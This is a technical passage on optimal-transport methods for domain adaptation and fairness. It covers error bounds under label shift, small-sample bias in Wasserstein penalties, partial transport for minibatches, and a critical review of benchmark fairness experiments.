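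Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that replaces $\beta$ with the average difference between the two domains' labelling rules. Under covariate shift this difference is zero, so matching the inputs is enough. But covariate shift has to hold for the features the classifier uses. Johansson and colleagues note that covariate shift in the images guarantees covariate shift in the features only if the feature map is invertible, meaning it discards no information.

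### When the distance is small but not zero

Training rarely produces an exact match. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, give a bound for imperfect matching that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, $D_{JS}$. This is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of two distributions from their equal mixture, and in bits it lies between 0 and 1. Write $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ for the label distributions in the two domains and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ for the feature distributions. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, if the labels diverge at least as much as the features,

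$$R_S + R_T \ge \tfrac12 \Big( \sqrt{D_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T)} - \sqrt{D_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)} \Big)^2 .$$

In the kettle example, the divergence between the label distributions is about 0.147. With perfectly matched features, the theorem guarantees a combined error of at least about 7 per cent, compared with 40 per cent from the base-rate inequality. The theorem's advantage is that training with the original adversarial domain classifier minimises the same divergence between feature distributions, so the bound applies directly when that training only partly succeeds. It also holds for any number of classes, and for methods that give the domain classifier the model's predictions as input along with the features.

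The theorem does not apply directly to Wasserstein distances. Suppose the feature map puts every kettle at 0.50 and every toaster at 0.51 in both domains. Turning the source distribution into the target requires moving 40 per cent of the mass by 0.01, so W1 is only 0.004. Yet a classifier with a threshold at 0.505 makes no errors in either domain.

This classifier works because its output changes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01. If the output can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula limits the difference between the two domains' average outputs to $K\,W_1$. Substituting this for the gap in predictions in the base-rate inequality gives

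$$R_S + R_T \ge |p_S - p_T| - K\,W_1(Z_S, Z_T),$$

where the error is now the average gap between the output and the true label. Separating the kettles from the toasters requires $K = 100$, which makes the bound $0.4 - 100 \times 0.004 = 0$. With $K = 10$, the combined error would be at least 0.36.

A small Wasserstein penalty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $K$. If a network divides all its features by ten, $W_1$ falls to a tenth, but a classifier ten times as steep gives the same predictions, and the product $K\,W_1$ stays the same. Shen and colleagues' upper bound is useful only if $K$ is moderate, but a moderate $K$ also makes the lower bound harder to avoid.

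A decision made at a sharp threshold has no finite $K$, so a small W1 may guarantee nothing about it, as with the lender's scores of 0.49 and 0.51. A small sliced distance is even weaker evidence. But if either distance is exactly zero, the full base-rate inequality applies.

### Classes and regions that exist in only one domain

With more than two classes, the total variation between the two sets of class proportions replaces the difference in base rates. In the extreme case of label shift, a class is missing from one domain. If toasters make up a fifth of the catalogue but none of the customer snapshots, a classifier with zero source error and perfectly matched features still labels a fifth of the snapshots as toasters, all wrongly. If a class appears only in the snapshots, the source has no labelled examples of it.

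One domain can also lack a region of the input space that the other covers, even when both contain every class. Johansson and colleagues give an example, restated here with photographs. Half of the images in each domain show kettles and half show toasters. In the catalogue, kettles always have dark backgrounds and toasters always have light ones, while in the snapshots the reverse is true. A network could use the shape of the object or the brightness of the background as its feature. Each has the same distribution in both domains and allows zero source error, but a classifier based on shape labels every snapshot correctly and one based on background gets them all wrong.

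The data cannot show which feature to use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this. Two target problems with the same inputs can have opposite labels in a region that contains target inputs but no source inputs, and the same labels everywhere else. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data are then identical in both problems, so a method that learns from them must make the same predictions in both. For at least one of the problems, those predictions are wrong for at least half of the target inputs in the region. Matching features may place these inputs next to labelled source examples, but that amounts to an assumption about their labels.

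The opposite situation is easier. If the source covers every kind of input in the target, equal distributions are unnecessary. A catalogue that is half kettles and half toasters already contains what a classifier needs for snapshots that are mostly kettles. Johansson and colleagues therefore propose a bound that penalises only a lack of coverage. It has three terms:

- the source error, with each example weighted by how much more common its features are in the target
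- a penalty for target features that are rare or absent in the source
- the extra error from any information that the feature map discards and that matters more in the target than in the source.

We can estimate the first two terms without target labels, but not the third. In the background example, a network that keeps only the brightness discards the shape. This removes no label information from the catalogue images but all of it from the snapshots, and only the third term reflects that loss.

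### Matching within classes

The usual response to these results is to compare kettles with kettles and toasters with toasters. Tachet des Combes and colleagues define generalised label shift as the condition that each class's features have the same distribution in both domains:

$$P_S(Z \mid Y = y) = P_T(Z \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for every class } y .$$

Ordinary label shift requires the images in each class to have the same distribution in both domains, which fails if the snapshots are darker than the catalogue photographs. The generalised condition requires this only of the features, so a network can learn to satisfy it. A perfect classifier's outputs satisfy it whatever the class proportions, but their overall distributions cannot match when the proportions differ. The same condition, with groups in place of domains, underlies equalised odds in fairness.

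Under generalised label shift, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the classifier's error rate on its worst source class. Suppose the classifier mislabels 2 per cent of catalogue kettles and 10 per cent of catalogue toasters. The condition ensures the same rates for snapshots. The source error is then 6 per cent and the target error is 2.8 per cent, and their sum of 8.8 per cent is well below the limit of 20 per cent.

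Matching domains directly within classes would require target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight the source classes to the target's proportions:

$$w_y = \frac{P_T(Y = y)}{P_S(Y = y)} .$$

In the example, each catalogue kettle gets a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and each toaster a weight of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. A Wasserstein penalty gives each image mass in proportion to its weight. The reweighted catalogue is 90 per cent kettles, like the snapshots, so a perfect match no longer forces any errors.

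But reweighting does not ensure that the right classes match. In the example with reversed labels, the proportions are already equal, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that a reweighted match implies generalised label shift if the feature space divides into separate regions, each containing all the examples of one class from both domains. They acknowledge that this assumption may seem strong. It also cannot be checked without target labels.

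The more general theorem bounds the mismatch within classes by the errors in both domains, divided by the target share of the rarest class. If that class makes up 10 per cent of the target, the bound multiplies the errors by ten. This theorem can't certify a match in practice either, because computing the bound requires the target error, which is what we wanted to know.

### What no feature map can correct

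Some methods penalise both the overall distance and the distance within classes. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that the two distances cannot both reach zero under label shift unless the features lose information about the classes. With two classes, the argument takes one line. If $A$ is the distribution of kettle features and $B$ the distribution of toaster features in both domains, an overall match requires

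$$0.5A + 0.5B = 0.9A + 0.1B ,$$

which simplifies to $A = B$. The features then can't distinguish kettles from toasters at all. Giving both penalties a high weight therefore pushes the network towards merging the classes, with only the classification loss pushing back.

Luo and Ren also prove that no feature map by itself can make the joint distribution of features and labels equal in the two domains, because changing the features does not change the label proportions. But they show that if the classes don't overlap in feature space, matching within classes still allows a single classifier to have zero error in both domains.

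When classes overlap, the best label depends on the class proportions. Suppose 60 per cent of catalogue images with a certain ambiguous shape show toasters. A classifier trained on the catalogue will label this shape as a toaster. Among snapshots, kettles are nine times as common as toasters, so about 86 per cent of snapshots with this shape show kettles. The classifier will therefore mislabel most of them, even if the features match perfectly within each class.

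Reweighting corrects this. For any classifier and any set of weights, Luo and Ren limit the difference between the reweighted source error and the target error to

$$2M \Big[ \mathrm{TV}(Y_S^w, Y_T) + \text{average within-class } \mathrm{TV} \Big],$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss, TV is total variation and $Y_S^w$ is the reweighted source label distribution. With the true weights and an exact match within classes, both terms are zero, so the reweighted source error equals the target error. This doesn't mean that the error is small, since a network that gives every image the same features can also satisfy both conditions.

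The result also requires the weights in the classification loss, so that the classifier learns the target's proportions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the target weights only for matching. Their classification loss gives every class equal importance to reduce the error on the worst class. In the example, the catalogue is already balanced, so a classifier trained with this loss would still learn to label the ambiguous shape as a toaster.

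### Estimating the target proportions

The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which nobody has observed. We can estimate them from the classifier's predictions if we know what kinds of errors it makes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues adapt a method that Lipton and colleagues proposed in 2018 for ordinary label shift. It uses the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{y,y'}$ is the share of source examples that the classifier labels $y$ and that truly belong to class $y'$. If $\mu_y$ is the share of target examples that the classifier labels $y$, then under generalised label shift

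$$\mu = C w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = C^{-1}\mu .$$

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of catalogue kettles and 80 per cent of catalogue toasters, and that it labels 83 per cent of the snapshots as kettles. The equations are

$$0.45\,w_K + 0.10\,w_T = 0.83, \qquad 0.05\,w_K + 0.40\,w_T = 0.17 ,$$

and their solution is $w_K = 1.8$ and $w_T = 0.2$. The true share of kettles is therefore 90 per cent. Simply counting the predictions would have given 83 per cent.

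The method requires every target class to appear in the source and $C$ to be invertible. With two classes, $C$ is invertible as long as the classifier predicts "kettle" at different rates for kettles and toasters. If the rates are close, a small error in $\mu$ causes a large error in the estimated share of kettles. With rates of 90 and 20 per cent, as here, an error of one percentage point in $\mu$ changes the estimate by about 1.4 points, compared with 10 points for rates of 55 and 45 per cent. To make the estimate more stable, Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace the matrix inverse with a least-squares fit that keeps the weights non-negative and makes the implied proportions add up to 1.

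The most demanding requirement is that the classifier make the same kinds of errors in both domains. Suppose poor lighting makes it recognise only 75 per cent of the kettles in the snapshots, instead of 90 per cent. It then labels 69.5 per cent of the snapshots as kettles, and the method estimates that 71 per cent are kettles. Matching the distributions within each class would remove this bias, but the weights are supposed to help achieve that match.

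Tachet des Combes and colleagues deal with this circularity by updating the weights during training. They start with every weight at 1. After each pass through the data, they estimate new weights from that pass's predictions, take the average of the old and new weights, and use it for matching in the next pass.

They prove that the weights stop changing once the source error is zero and the reweighted features match, but the final weights may be wrong. The original failure is an example. If the network reaches zero source error and a perfect match while all the weights are still 1, it labels half of the snapshots as kettles. The confusion matrix shows no errors, so the method estimates that half of the snapshots are kettles and keeps the weights at 1. The target error stays at 40 per cent or more.

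## What statistical theory and simulation say about small and unequal samples

The theorems on accuracy and label proportions describe whole populations, but training compares samples. Two samples from the same population almost never contain the same scores, so the Wasserstein distance between them is positive even when there is no difference to correct. This excess can be large in a minibatch and depends mostly on the size of the smaller group.

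### Why identical groups look different

Suppose two groups have the same score distribution, uniform between 0 and 1, and a minibatch contains $n$ people from each. The optimal transport plan pairs people of equal rank, so $W_2^2$ is the average of $(U_{(i)}-V_{(i)})^2$, where $U_{(i)}$ and $V_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest scores in the two samples. We can derive the expected value of $W_2^2$ in three steps.

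1. The two scores at rank $i$ are independent and have the same mean, $i/(n+1)$. The expected squared gap between them is therefore twice the variance of either one.
2. For uniform scores, that variance is $\dfrac{i(n+1-i)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$.
3. The sum of $i(n+1-i)$ over all ranks is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, which gives

$$\mathbb E\big[W_2^2\big] = \frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)/6}{(n+1)^2(n+2)} = \frac{1}{3(n+1)} .$$

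The expected squared distance is about 0.037 with 8 people per group, which corresponds to a W2 of roughly 0.19, and falls to 0.0033 with 99 per group. Averaging over many minibatches does not remove the excess, because every batch has the same positive expectation.

If the scores cover a range of width $s$ instead of 1, every gap is multiplied by $s$ and the expected squared distance becomes $s^2/(3(n+1))$. Training can therefore lower the penalty by squeezing everyone's scores together, even though the groups already match.

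To see how strong this pressure is, suppose the most accurate predictions are uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups. The model minimises squared error plus $\lambda$ times the minibatch $W_2^2$, and all it can do is pull predictions towards 0.5 until they cover a range $s$. This adds $(1-s)^2/12$ to the error, and the best compromise is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + 4\lambda/(n+1)} .$$

With $\lambda=1$, the range shrinks to 0.69 for batches with 8 people per group, but only to 0.96 for batches with 99. Everyone keeps their rank, so a measure such as AUC would not change. But with the smaller batches, a lender with a threshold of 0.8 would approve about 7 per cent of applicants instead of 20 per cent, and the penalty would not have made the groups any more equal.

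### When one group is small

For samples of $n$ and $m$ uniform scores, the expected squared distance is roughly $\frac{1}{6n}+\frac{1}{6m}$. Two samples of 500 give about 0.0007. Samples of 990 and 10 have the same total but give about 0.017, 25 times as much. The sample of 10 accounts for 99 per cent of that, so collecting more data on the larger group would barely reduce it.

A model can also fit the noise in a small group. Suppose again that the two populations are identical, but the training data include only 20 minority members. The mean of 20 uniform scores typically misses the true mean by about 0.065. If these 20 score 0.065 too low, a model that can shift a whole group's scores will raise the minority's scores by about that much. This makes the scores look fairer on the training data but creates a gap in favour of the minority among new applicants. With 2,000 minority members, the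 typical error would be 0.0065.

Jiang and colleagues give a sample size that is enough to limit this kind of discrepancy. Suppose there are $k$ groups with continuous scores between 0 and 1. If the smallest group, and the sample that represents the barycentre, have at least

$$N_{\min} \ge \frac{16\,k^2\log(2k/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

members, then with probability $1-\delta$ the weighted W1 distance to the barycentre is at most $\varepsilon$ larger in the population than in the sample. The proof bounds the largest gap between each group's observed and true cumulative distributions. The condition depends on the smallest group, so a large total is not enough.

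For two groups, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the condition requires about 28,000 members in the smaller group. For the four groups that Jiang and colleagues form from race and sex in the Adult dataset, it requires about 130,000 in the smallest group, four times the size of the entire training set. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constants are loose. If the same inequality is applied directly to the W1 distance between two groups, about 880 people in each group are enough for an error of at most 0.1.

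A more serious limitation is that the proof applies only to a model fixed before the sample is drawn. Training fits the model to make the distance small on that same sample, so the training distance will tend to underestimate the distance on new data. The gap is probably modest for a logistic regression with many more people than parameters. But a large neural network can match a small group's training scores almost exactly, and the lemma does not bound the distance on new data.

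### Tests and confidence intervals

An auditor with fresh data can estimate the distance and ask how uncertain the estimate is. *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* proves that, under conditions on the smoothness and tails of the scores, the estimated squared distance approximately follows a normal distribution in large samples. This gives the confidence interval

$$\hat W_2^2 \pm z\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1n+\tfrac1m},$$

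where $\hat\sigma$ is a standard deviation estimated from the two samples and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For the same $\hat\sigma$, groups of 950 and 50 give an interval 2.3 times as wide as two groups of 500.

The interval is valid only if the two distributions differ. When they are equal, $\sigma$ is zero, and the estimate can only err upwards because a squared distance is never negative. An auditor therefore cannot use the theorem to test for exact equality, but can choose a tolerance $\Delta$ and test the null hypothesis that W2 is at least $\Delta$. Rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the distributions are nearly equal. The test treats the model as unfair unless there is enough evidence otherwise, which a small sample will usually not provide.

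The paper tested the method on simulated normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a tolerance of 1. The table shows how often the test declared the groups nearly equal:

| People per group | True distance 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.4% | 16.7% | 51.3% | 83.9% |
| 200 | 5.9% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |

The first column should be 5 per cent, so the test is slightly too lenient in small samples. It detects near-equality well when the true distance is far below the tolerance. But a tolerance of one standard deviation is much looser than most auditors would accept, and testing with a strict tolerance requires far more people.

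In the paper's logistic regression experiment on the Adult data, women's selection rate reached 0.8 of men's, a common threshold for disparate impact, once $W_2^2$ fell below 0.00225. Two samples of about 150 uniform scores each, drawn from the same population, have an expected $W_2^2$ of that size. Adult scores are less spread out, so they would produce less noise, but an estimate from a few dozen people could easily be mostly noise.

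The theorem covers every $W_p$ with $p$ above 1. Gordaliza Pastor's doctoral thesis, *Fair Learning*, extends it to $W_1$, the distance that can be interpreted directly as an average gap in selection rates. The thesis also develops bootstrap methods, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, for comparing several distributions with their barycentre.

Other tests start from the hypothesis that the model is fair. A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a distance as large as the real one. Shuffled groups have the same sizes as the real ones, so this automatically accounts for the excess in small samples. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2026), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, object that permutation tests scale poorly. Their own statistic is the smallest squared Wasserstein distance between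 the observed data and any data on which the model would be fair. For a linear regression and the criterion of equal mean predictions, their formula simplifies to

$$T = \frac{p_0\,p_1\,(\text{gap in mean predictions})^2}{\|\rho\|^2},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares and $\rho$ is the vector of coefficients. In experiments on synthetic data, the test had higher specificity than permutation tests, meaning fewer false alarms about fair models.

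However, Li and colleagues test only for equal average predictions or equal average errors, so they would miss a difference in spread. When a test's null hypothesis is fairness, failing to find a gap among 30 people is weak evidence that none exists.

### What happens in many dimensions

Scores are one-dimensional, so estimates of the distance between their distributions improve fairly quickly as samples grow. For two samples from one population, W1 shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many people. Estimates improve much more slowly for features, which usually have many dimensions. *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost* cites the classical result that, for points spread evenly over a cube with $d\ge 3$ dimensions, the distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it then takes $2^d$ times as much data, or about a thousand times as much for $d=10$.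 With hundreds of features, no realistic amount of data would be enough unless the features lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

Slicing avoids this slowdown. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical and Topological Properties of Sliced Probability Divergences*, prove that the sampling error of a sliced distance has a bound that does not depend on $d$. This is because each projection is a one-dimensional problem with the same error bound, and averaging over directions cannot increase it. For distributions with light enough tails, the guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/2}$ for sliced W1 and $n^{-1/4}$ for sliced W2.

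Their simulations support the theory. They drew pairs of samples from the same normal distribution in 2 to 100 dimensions. Sliced W2 approached zero at the same rate regardless of dimension, while plain W2 did so more slowly as the dimension increased. The sliced distances also needed fewer images than the plain ones to approach zero on random subsets of the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Nadjahi and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution with variance 4 and compared them with samples of the same size from normal distributions with a range of variances. The sliced distances were smallest at the correct variance, but plain W1 was smallest at a different one, so a model trained to minimise W1 would have learned the wrong spread.

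The drawback of slicing is a weaker signal. If two distributions differ only by a shift, their sliced W2 distance is the length of the shift divided by $\sqrt d$. This is because the squared lengths of the shift's projections on $d$ perpendicular axes add up to its full squared length, so the average squared projection is $1/d$ of the total. With 256 features, a shift of length 1 gives a sliced W2 of 1/16.

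If the features follow a standard normal distribution, sampling noise alone gives two samples of 20 an expected squared sliced W2 of about 0.23 in any number of dimensions. In 256 dimensions, a shift of length 1 between the domains adds only $1/256$, or about 0.004. It would take more than a thousand images per domain for the shift to contribute as much as the noise. Plain W2 does even worse, because the shift adds 1 to its square, while two samples of 20 from the same 256-dimensional distribution have an expected squared distance of more than 400.

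Choosing directions at random adds a second source of error. Nadjahi and colleagues prove that this error falls with the square root of the number of directions and grows with how much the one-dimensional distances vary between directions. For the mean shift in 256 dimensions, the estimated squared distance is typically off by about 45 per cent with 10 directions and 12 per cent with 128. Unlike the excess from small samples, this error averages to zero over repeated draws, so drawing new directions at every step removes it over time.

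### Wrong pairings in minibatches

Minibatches also cause the mispairing seen in DeepJDOT, where an image's best partner may be missing from the batch. *Improving Mini-batch Optimal Transport via Partial Transportation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five source points at heights 1 to 5 and five target points at the same heights, one unit to the right. The optimal plan for the full set pairs points of equal height. But if the batch contains source points 1, 2 and 3 and target points 3, 4 and 5, the optimal plan for the batch pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 4 and 3 with 5. All three pairs are wrong, even though source point 3's true partner is in the batch.

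Random differences in class counts between batches force some images to pair with images of the wrong class, even without label shift. Suppose both domains are half kettles and half toasters. If a batch has 8 random images from each domain, the numbers of kettles differ by 1.6 on average, and about 20 per cent of the source images must pair with the wrong class. With 500 images per domain, the share falls to 2.5 per cent. The share rises with more classes. With 65 equally common classes and 65 images per domain, about half of the images must pair with the wrong class. These errors add to any caused by a real difference in class proportions.

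A wrong pair pulls two classes together in feature space. *Optimal transport meets noisy label robust loss and MixUp regularization* (2022) links such pairs to negative transfer, where adaptation makes a model worse on the target. One response is to stop requiring that every image find a partner. Fatras and colleagues proposed this in 2021 in a method called JUMBOT, which uses unbalanced transport:

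$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\; \langle C,\pi\rangle + \tau D(\pi_1,\mu) + \tau D(\pi_2,\nu) .$$

The first term is the usual transport cost. The other two penalise the plan when the mass it takes from each source image, $\pi_1$, or delivers to each target image, $\pi_2$, differs from that image's share of the batch. When a pairing has a higher transport cost than the penalty for skipping it, the plan moves little mass between those images.

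Choosing $\tau$ is difficult. With one source image, one target image and Kullback-Leibler divergence as $D$, the plan moves a share $e^{-C/(2\tau)}$ of the mass. For $C=1$ and $\tau=1$ this is 61 per cent. If the network doubles the scale of its features, the squared distance $C$ becomes 4 and the share drops to 14 per cent, although the images are the same. Nguyen and colleagues point out that $\tau$ therefore needs retuning whenever the costs change scale.

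They propose partial transport, which fixes the share $s$ of mass to move and finds the optimal plan for moving it. In the example with five heights, setting $s=1/3$ keeps only the correct pair, 3 with 3. Rescaling the features does not change the plan. The plan is also simple to compute, because adding a dummy point to each batch to absorb the leftover mass turns the problem into ordinary transport.

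Nguyen and colleagues compared all three kinds of transport on handwritten and street-number digits, on Office-Home (photographs and drawings of everyday objects) and on VisDA (synthetic and real images). In a fourth task, the target contained only 25 of the Office-Home classes. The table gives target accuracy, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Plain (DeepJDOT) | Unbalanced (JUMBOT) | Partial |
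|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Office-Home | 64.6% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| VisDA | 62.4% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Office-Home, 25 target classes | 62.1% | 76.0% | 78.0% |

Relaxing the plan made a large difference. In the last task, plain transport gained almost nothing over the 61.4 per cent reached by a network without adaptation, while the relaxed versions gained about 15 points. The choice between the relaxed versions mattered much less, and their differences on digits and Office-Home are too small to favour either.

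The best values of $s$ were 0.8 to 0.9 on digits, 0.5 to 0.7 on Office-Home and 0.75 on VisDA. This fits the explanation, since batches from a dataset with many classes contain more images without a proper partner. When $s$ was too high, wrong pairs remained, and when it was too low, the plan dropped correct pairs and learning slowed. But Nguyen and colleagues used target labels both to find these values and to choose the best checkpoint from each run. Someone without target labels could do neither, so the reported accuracies are optimistic for all the methods.

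Partial transport is less suitable for fairness penalties on scores because, when a real disparity exists, it leaves out the pairs of people whose scores differ most between groups.

### Comparing the remedies

Group-balanced sampling controls how many people each minibatch takes from each group. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of the data, a random batch of 100 has about 5 minority members, and for uniform scores the expected excess in $W_2^2$ is about 0.035. Taking 50 from each group reduces this to 0.0065, but the task loss then needs weights to restore the original proportions. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues use a related scheme that draws about a fifth of each group at every step, or a fifth of each combination of group and label for equalised odds. Every batch then includes every group, but still has few members of a small group.

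In domain adaptation, balancing the source batch by class causes the same forced pairings as in DeepJDOT if the target's proportions are unequal.

Larger samples reduce both the excess and the mispairing. Enlarging the sample takes little computation for scores, and Risser and colleagues' method of computing ranks on the whole training set makes the excess negligible when both groups have thousands of members. For features, GPU memory usually limits the sample size. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compute the transport plan for a large batch in the computer's main memory, then send the matched pairs to the GPU in smaller batches. On VisDA, this raised the accuracy of plain transport from 62.4 to 69.1 per cent and of partial transport from 73.6 to 76.0 per cent. It slightly lowered the accuracy of unbalanced transport, whose plans spread each image's mass over more partners and are harder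 to split up. Storing scores or features from earlier steps also enlarges the sample, but the stored values come from an older version of the model.

A debiased estimate subtracts the distance that two samples from the same group would have. With two independent samples of equal size from each group, $A$ and $A'$ from one and $B$ and $B'$ from the other, it is

$$W_2^2(A,B) - \tfrac12 W_2^2(A,A') - \tfrac12 W_2^2(B,B') .$$

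When the groups have identical uniform scores, all three distances have the expectation $s^2/(3(n+1))$, so the estimate averages zero for every range $s$, and squeezing the scores no longer lowers that average. If one group's scores are a copy of the other's shifted by $c$, the estimate averages exactly $c^2$. Sinkhorn divergences, which smooth the transport plan to make it faster to compute, include a similar subtraction. However, a single batch can give a negative value, and each group must supply two samples, so a batch with 17 women would leave only 8 for each sample.

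Debiasing corrects an estimate on average but does not reduce its noise, and balanced sampling repeats the same few people more often without adding information about anyone else. If the training data contain 20 members of a group, the group's true distribution remains uncertain even after a perfect match on those 20. Reducing that uncertainty requires data from more members of the group, and checking the result requires members who were not in the training data.

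## Fairness experiments on benchmark datasets

Experiments on benchmark datasets test penalised models on people who were not in the training data. Wasserstein penalties usually narrow the gap between groups on this new data as well as on the training data. How much they reduce accuracy is harder to judge from the published results, partly because a model that gives everyone the same decision also has no gap.

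### An early test on four datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested their W1 penalty on four public datasets in 2019. In Adult, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the four groups combine race (Black or white) and sex (male or female). German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants in two age groups, each labeled a good or bad risk. Bank Marketing has 41,188 customers in five age groups, and the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. In Communities and Crime, the task is to identify communities with a high crime rate, and the eight groups are based on racial composition.

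Their main measure of unfairness adds up W1, the threshold-averaged gap in selection rates, over every pair of groups. The table shows some of the results on Adult:

| Method | Error at threshold 0.5 | Disparity at 0.5 | Summed pairwise disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.142 | 0.413 | 0.806 |
| Shifting each group's scores | 0.165 | 0.327 | 1.058 |
| Constrained optimisation | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.166 |
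| W1 penalty | 0.199 | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| W1 penalty, attribute not an input | 0.230 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| Matching ranks after training | 0.174 | 0.013 | 0.042 |

Across the six pairs formed by the four groups, the W1 penalty reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 0.7. Shifting each group's scores by a constant, which aims for parity only at a threshold of 0.5, increased the summed disparity.

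The increase in error from 0.142 to 0.199 removes more than half of the ordinary model's improvement over predicting a low income for everyone. About 24 per cent of people in Adult have high incomes, so that prediction would have an error of about 0.24. The ordinary model improved on this by about 10 percentage points, the penalised model by 4, and the version without the sensitive attribute by only 1.

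Jiang and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, shown in the last row of the table. It does not change the trained model, but replaces each person's score with the barycentre score of the same rank. It reached almost the same disparity as the penalty, with a lower error at a threshold of 0.5 but a slightly higher error averaged over all thresholds (0.214 against 0.208). It requires each person's group to be known when the model is in use.

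### Near-constant decisions

On the other three datasets, the penalised model probably made the same decision for almost everyone. Its error was very close to the share of the minority class, which is the error of a model that always predicts the majority class:

| Dataset | Minority class | Error without penalty | Error with W1 penalty | Disparity at 0.5 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 30% | 0.248 | 0.306 | 0 |
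| Bank Marketing | 11% | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.001 |
| Communities and Crime | 30% | 0.116 | 0.313 | 0 |

The shares are for the full datasets, and those in a random test set would differ by about this much. If the match is not a coincidence, the model predicted that every loan applicant was a good risk, that almost no customer would open a deposit, and that no community had a high crime rate. Such predictions satisfy demographic parity automatically.

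This is an inference, since the published tables do not include selection rates, but two other numbers support it. The Communities and Crime test set has 499 communities in eight groups. If the model had labelled even one community as high-crime, the disparity at 0.5 would have been more than 0.01, but the table gives zero. The error also barely depends on the threshold. Averaged over 100 thresholds, it is 0.315 on Communities and Crime and 0.311 on German Credit. If every community had a score of 0.3, the true average, the averaged error would be about 0.42, so 0.315 suggests that nearly all the scores were close to zero.

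This may be because Jiang and colleagues chose hyperparameters by summed disparity, which was also their main result. Selecting on disparity alone doesn't rule out a model that has stopped predicting anything. Some of the settings they tried also left out the task loss entirely.

These results therefore provide little evidence about how much parity must increase error. With a variant of rank matching that used the whole population's scores as the target, the error on German Credit stayed at 0.248 while the summed disparity fell from 0.103 to 0.025. On Bank Marketing, the error rose only from 0.094 to 0.097 while the disparity fell from 0.61 to 0.063. On Communities and Crime, however, every method that Jiang and colleagues tried had an error of at least 0.289, and Generali Lince and colleagues also found that parity increased error substantially.

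Jiang and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.0001 or less, which they attribute to the deterministic baseline model. These do not include the uncertainty from a small test set. German Credit has 330 test applicants, so an error rate of 0.306 has a standard error of about 0.025, and a difference of 0.01 between two methods amounts to about three of them.

### Neural networks and the weight on the penalty

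Risser and colleagues added a W2 penalty to a small neural network and trained it on Adult, with men and women as the groups. They also trained a logistic regression with a W1 penalty, modelled on the earlier method.

| Model | Accuracy | Ratio of selection rates | True-positive rate, men / women | False-positive rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
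| Network with W2 penalty | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| Logistic regression with W1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.44 |

The penalised network's accuracy of 0.78 was only slightly better than the 0.76 of a model that predicts a low income for everyone. Unlike that model, it identified more than 80 per cent of the high earners in both groups. It narrowed the gap by selecting more men and many more women, which raised the false-positive rate for both. The ratio of selection rates was still below the 0.8 threshold for disparate impact.

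The logistic regression came much closer to parity, but it was much less accurate than the constant prediction. Jiang and colleagues' own version had an accuracy of about 0.80 on the same dataset, although with four groups instead of two. The same kind of penalty can evidently produce very different models, depending on how researchers tune it and when they stop training.

For images, Risser and colleagues used CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network predicted whether annotators had labelled a person "attractive", and the groups were people labelled young and not young. The ratio of selection rates increased steadily as the weight on the penalty rose to about 0.0055. The ratio could reach about 0.6 with little loss of accuracy, but ratios above 0.8 always came with a large loss.

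Training became unstable at weights above about 0.005. Some runs gave much the same results as runs at a lower weight, some were fair but inaccurate, and some were inaccurate and less fair, with a ratio of about 0.3. A higher weight therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, and a single run at a high weight is weak evidence about a method.

Risser and colleagues also tested their variant that matches squared errors instead of scores. The two versions had similar effects at moderate weights, but at higher weights the squared-error version made the two groups' accuracies nearly equal, as intended.

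They then looked at the photographs whose scores had changed most under the squared-error penalty. Scores rose most, by up to 0.48, for people with glasses or relatively dark tans, and fell most, by up to 0.61, for women with very pale skin and no glasses. Glasses are 4.7 times as common among the older people in CelebA, so the network seems to have used them as a sign of age. Six photographs are only an illustration, but they fit the theory for predictors that lack the sensitive attribute, in which a person's score changes because of features typical of a group.

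### When the training labels are wrong

In most of these experiments, accuracy means agreement with the recorded labels. In CelebA, the labels are annotators' opinions about who is attractive, and those opinions may favour younger people. If so, a drop in accuracy could mean that the model no longer reproduces the annotators' prejudice.

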